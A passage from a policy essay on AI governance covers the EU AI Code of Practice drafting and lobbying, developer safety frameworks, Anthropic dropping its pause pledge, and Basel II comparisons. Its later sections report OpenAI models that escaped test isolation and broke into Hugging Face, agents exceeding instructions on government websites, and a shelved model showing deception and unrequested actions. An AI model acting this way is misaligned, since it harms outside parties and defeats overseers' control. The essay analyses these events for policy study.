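"Must consider" means a developer has to draw on these examples when it compiles its list of possible risks, then decide which of them are systemic for its model. Protection for privacy and the environment therefore ended up somewhat stronger than in November 2024, while protection against discrimination ended up weaker. A developer can still conclude that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out.

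Critics who worried most about catastrophes had more reason to be pleased. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI praised the appendices on dangerous capabilities and tendencies as "pretty state-of-the-art". AI safety researchers had also long studied the four risks that remained compulsory. Groups that worked on discrimination, privacy and other rights lost more of what the first draft had offered them.

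### What the public and employees may learn

Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, except for passages that were dangerous or too commercially sensitive. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The public record does not show who asked for this change. AI Frontiers still considered the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had never published a safety framework.

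The wording on whistleblowers also became weaker. Under the November 2024 draft, developers were to "afford appropriate whistleblowing protections". The final text lists not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities as one of seven examples of "a healthy risk culture". EU whistleblower law applies separately, but the chairs considered it too limited. In a statement published with the final chapter, they asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025.

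### Who could talk to the drafters

Because developers were the "main addressees" of the code, the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and a fourth followed in late March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly half of the invitees on the reported list were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were possible by then.

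Everyone else depended on large online meetings. According to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer polls. But participants said they had to apply in advance for a speaking slot, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion. They submitted questions through an app, and the organisers usually took the ten with the most votes. Nicole Pfister Fetz, general secretary of the European Writers' Council, had asked without success for a full list of individual participants, so she wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. The council called the procedure flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

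The Commission described the process as inclusive and transparent, and said the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions" with developers. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received the promised minutes. The chairs did not respond directly to this accusation in their closing statement. They wrote that the safety chapter incorporated feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had required "difficult trade-offs".

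Separate workshops were reasonable in themselves, since developers knew best which tests were practical. Keeping the minutes from everyone else is harder to defend, because critics could not answer arguments they had not heard. The complaints continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as it finished the text. Others had no fourth public draft to comment on.

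The campaign groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft award for its work as a business partner, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties were not illegal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published in April 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter in June to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

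### The companies' complaints and signatures

Companies thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true of the general meetings but not of the workshops. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the drafts went beyond the act. The American government sided with the companies, and its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025).

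These complaints were stronger because the code was voluntary. The Commission had to offer the large developers enough to get them to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative said. Academics and campaign groups had no threat comparable to refusing to sign. Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out, but others feared that leaving would weaken the code.

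Most of the large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. All these developers remain subject to the act if they offer their models in the EU.

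### Enforcement up to late 2026

The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them at first. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement would begin in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for those already on the market. The act allows the AI Office to demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

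On that timetable, the AI Office had held these powers over newer models for only four months by early December 2026. The chairs had doubted that it was ready. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the total staff working on the act to grow to 200, with higher pay to attract experts. They also wanted the safety chapter reviewed about every two years. Signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code.

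In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act itself, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The main change would postpone the act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. The proposal did not move the enforcement date for the most capable models. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) objected that the package threatened to weaken protections and that powerful corporations were behind it. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two groups that had investigated the code, compared the proposals with technology companies' lobbying positions.

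On 19 February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts developers from a duty in the act to keep records of the energy they use (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). The complaint concerns transparency rather than safety, but like the dispute over discrimination, it raises the question of whether a voluntary code can narrow what the law requires.

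There is little public evidence yet of how developers use the safety chapter. They send their full reports to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often a company has relied on an exception to outside evaluation. Some critics have begun to judge developers against the code. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the testing practices of eight developers with the code's requirements. Four of the eight had not signed the safety chapter. The legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concluded that the code gives developers considerable discretion in how they comply.

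### Compared with the bank consultation of 2001

Critics of the European code could comment earlier in the drafting than critics of Basel II, but they had less time to read. The Basel Committee had worked on internal ratings for more than a year before it published the details in January 2001, and it then allowed 135 days for comments. In Europe, anyone could make suggestions before a first draft existed, and three rounds of comments let critics respond to changes. But the rounds lasted only 60 days in total, and one ran over Christmas. The short deadlines favoured companies with large policy teams over civil society groups, many of which had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

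The Basel Committee was more open about the comments it received. It posted most of the letters, so readers can still compare the requests of the German banks or the LSE group with the final rules. For the European code, the best evidence of who asked for what comes from leaked papers and participants willing to talk, so a few requests by Google and Microsoft are easier to trace than most requests by academics.

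An objection to the basic design was less likely to succeed in Europe than in Basel, at least formally. No law prevented the Basel Committee from abandoning internal models in 2001, although its members had already invested years in them. The European drafters had to work within an act that required developers to evaluate their own models. The act left developers more freedom than banks had under the IRB approach, which used a fixed formula. The drafters could add outside evaluation, which the act mentions only as one way of testing, but they could not take the assessment away from developers. Only the EU's lawmakers could do that, by amending the act.

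## How critics of AI companies' safety frameworks were heard

Some developers had written their own safety frameworks well before the European code. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. These frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

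### What a framework commits a developer to

The frameworks usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic uses better protection against theft and filters that block dangerous content, both of which it switched on in May 2025. It left the safeguards for much more capable models largely unspecified, hoping to define them later.

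OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold did not rule out a release, but it required stronger safeguards.

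Unlike a bank under the IRB approach, an AI developer normally chooses the tests, sets the threshold, judges the result and decides which safeguards are enough. It can also rewrite the framework.

### What reviewers objected to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify how capable a model would have to be before they paused development. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%.

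Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, objected that developers mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one part of risk. A model that correctly answers 80% of the questions in a virology exam may add little danger if would-be attackers lack equipment, but a great deal if they lack only knowledge. Touzet and colleagues suggested that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, that independent experts audit the estimates, and that regulators compare them with limits set in advance. The two papers share several authors from SaferAI, a non-profit, so neither independently confirms the other.

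This remedy would bring AI regulation closer to Basel II. Touzet and colleagues cite finance as a field in which risk models have reduced risk. But German banks understated risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold, even with models their supervisor had approved. A developer whose release date depended on its own risk estimate would be tempted to do much the same.

Self-assessment also depends on employees the company can reorganise. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety.

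Critics had also long objected to companies' freedom to revise their own frameworks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. SaferAI called that revision a step backwards.

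### The developers' case for flexibility

Anthropic (2026) defended flexibility in detail when it rewrote its policy that February. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

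OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a related point about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. Safety cases can be very rigorous in aviation and nuclear power, but according to OpenAI, that rigor is harder to achieve for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Supporters of internal models had also argued that fixed rules go out of date, and the argument is stronger for AI. A company loan in 2004 was much like one in 1988. In 2023 people mostly used language models for conversation, but by early 2026 the models could operate computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. If a developer could never change its tests, they would soon be useless. However, the freedom to change them also lets the developer lower a standard that has become inconvenient.

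### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this requirement with promises that depend on competitors. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

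| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard, at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
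| Competitors are close and some have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the other rows. The old pledge would have mattered most in that case, because developers are most tempted to skip safeguards in a close race.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

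Competition of this kind was one reason bank regulators agreed on a common minimum in 1988. Anthropic wants something similar for AI. Its policy recommends measures for the whole industry, ideally enforced by third parties, but the company no longer promises to follow them on its own.

In exchange, the company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it would grade its own progress. It also provided for review by outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, who could publish their criticisms. But this review was required only if a report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic would decide whether both conditions applied, and it said none of its models yet required such a review.

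Outsiders had no formal opportunity to object before Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

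On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers, who cited the February decision, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

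### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had tried to isolate the models and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

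OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

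OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR. But Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job", said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

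Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that OpenAI had still been working out its rules during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been discussing with outsiders how to keep AI models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

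Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule, and the researchers may have broken it while doing what they thought was their job. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence behind the company's decision.

It is clearer how much METR depended on OpenAI. A bank supervisor has a legal right to inspect a bank's books, but METR was at OpenAI by invitation and relied on the company's employees to explain what had happened. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or narrow its access. Even if it does neither, other employees may now be more cautious when talking to evaluators.

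*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Their letter, which had no legal force, also asked OpenAI to continue a pause, announced in September, until independent oversight existed.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed down twice in September. It first paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. The following week, on 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October.

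Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had failed the company's safety and alignment tests, including on honesty.

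Here test results led OpenAI to give up a flagship release even though it was in a close race. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Its public explanation included no score, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed a fixed standard or the company had raised its standard after the summer's incidents.

OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. The tests and OpenAI's public interests therefore pointed to the same decision, so the episode cannot show what would have happened if they had conflicted.

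OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

### Illinois requires independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Outside oversight had supporters among both critics and companies. Schuett and colleagues recommended it in 2024, and Touzet and colleagues wanted experts to audit developers' risk estimates. In its February policy, Anthropic wrote that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments were adequate, and that auditors or similar bodies might do so in the meantime. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked governments to support independent assessments. The Illinois law is therefore a doubtful example of critics defeating the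 industry, although this evidence doesn't show who persuaded the legislators.

The law's effect will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. If the Illinois audits are equally narrow, a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

### Do the same features matter?

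The table uses the same test for the AI cases as for the bank critics, who did best when they had an ally with a vote.

| Demand | Figures | Workable alternative | Ally with authority | Companies' interest | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge to pause | No agreed measure | The old policy | None known | Against | Anthropic dropped the pledge |
| Protect staff who work with outside evaluators | None | Clear written rules | None known | Mixed | OpenAI defended the dismissals |
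| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Delay | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Mixed | OpenAI shelved the model |
| Require independent audits | Few | Yes | Illinois legislators | Mixed | Law passed, audits from 2028 |

Again, the two demands that succeeded had the support of someone with the authority to meet them. This is partly true by definition, since only legislators can pass a law and only a company can shelve its own model. These four prominent cases also cannot represent every criticism that developers received.

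The importance of figures is clearer. In 2005 Powell used the banks' own calculations in QIS-4 to argue publicly for keeping the leverage ratio. The figures in the GPT-6.1 Astra case stayed inside the company, so they could persuade only people who worked there. Ambiguous figures hampered even Anthropic, which had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Its own uncertainty produced what it called "a weak external case".

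The companies' commercial interests also mattered. The demand that a company pause regardless of what its competitors did conflicted most directly with those interests, and it failed.

### Where the comparison fails

AI safety has no agreed unit, whereas bank capital is an amount of money that accountants can check. Supervisors could compare different banks' results for the same portfolio in euros, but two developers' arguments about biological weapons may share no common measure. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal that borrows from bank regulation, Mehta (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and adds that markets do not constantly reprice a developer's risk, and that nobody can rescue the world from an out-of-control AI system the way a central bank can lend to failing banks.

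AI developers seldom need permission in advance, unlike banks that use internal models. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and another officer normally decide whether to go ahead, and even the European code does not require a regulator's approval. Critics of AI developers have to convince each company separately or persuade a legislature to act, whereas Basel II's critics had one committee to convince.

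AI rules also change much faster. Basel II took five years from the first proposal to the final text, while Anthropic issued four versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.3, between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision gives critics more chances to win a change, but it also lets a company drop a commitment before critics have organised a response.

Perhaps the largest difference is that AI developers themselves warn of danger, whereas in 2001 banks mostly complained that the proposed capital requirements were too high. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development. Critics and developers therefore often agree that the danger exists and disagree about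 who should slow down first. Even so, a company can endorse a warning without changing what it does.

A later crisis also let others judge the bank critics' predictions. Nobody knows yet which warnings about AI will prove right, so the attention a critic received doesn't show that the critic deserved it.

### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta proposes to measure AI risk so that faster progress automatically triggers stronger safeguards, much as riskier loans require more capital. The plan covers models that developers use internally, often before release. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is meant to capture how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

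effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train, and its developer scores its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^25. If the developer instead argues for 0.4 and 0.1, the result falls by 60% although the model is the same. Mehta recognises that companies could game the measure this way, as banks did with risk-weighted assets. The proposed remedies are standard scoring tables, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

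A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. If fully independent experts test a model for 1,000 hours, the developer gets credit for all 1,000 if they had full access to the model's internals, but only 200 if they had the access of ordinary users. The weights are placeholders, but they would reward companies for giving evaluators such as METR more access. A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to make it misbehave. Models with poor scores would face stricter isolation, slower deployment and more audits.

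The main measure has two serious faults. An isolated model has almost no reach, so it appears almost harmless. Mehta adds a small minimum score for very capable models and would recalculate the score whenever their reach changes. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the models that broke into Hugging Face. Their reach changed only when they escaped, and a new score would then have been too late.

The measure's other fault is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous, their relative scores stay the same, and the measure rises only if they also use more computing power. The measure could therefore stay low while danger built up across the system, as VaR did before 2008. Mehta would also watch tests of dangerous capabilities and performance on standard tasks, which should detect part of such an increase.

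The other half of the plan is more practical because it needs no common unit. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would alert experts with prepared responses. If the same trick got around the safeguards on two companies' models, the clearing house could see a pattern that neither company could see alone. Persaud had wanted bank supervisors to pool confidential information for a similar reason.

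Mehta suggests two American agencies for the job, but neither has the power to demand such reports, so the plan would begin as a voluntary trial. Mehta concedes that the plan could create "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank rules work. A trial could at least show whether different trained evaluators would give the same model the same score. Banks did badly on a similar test in QIS-4, when several assessed identical loans.
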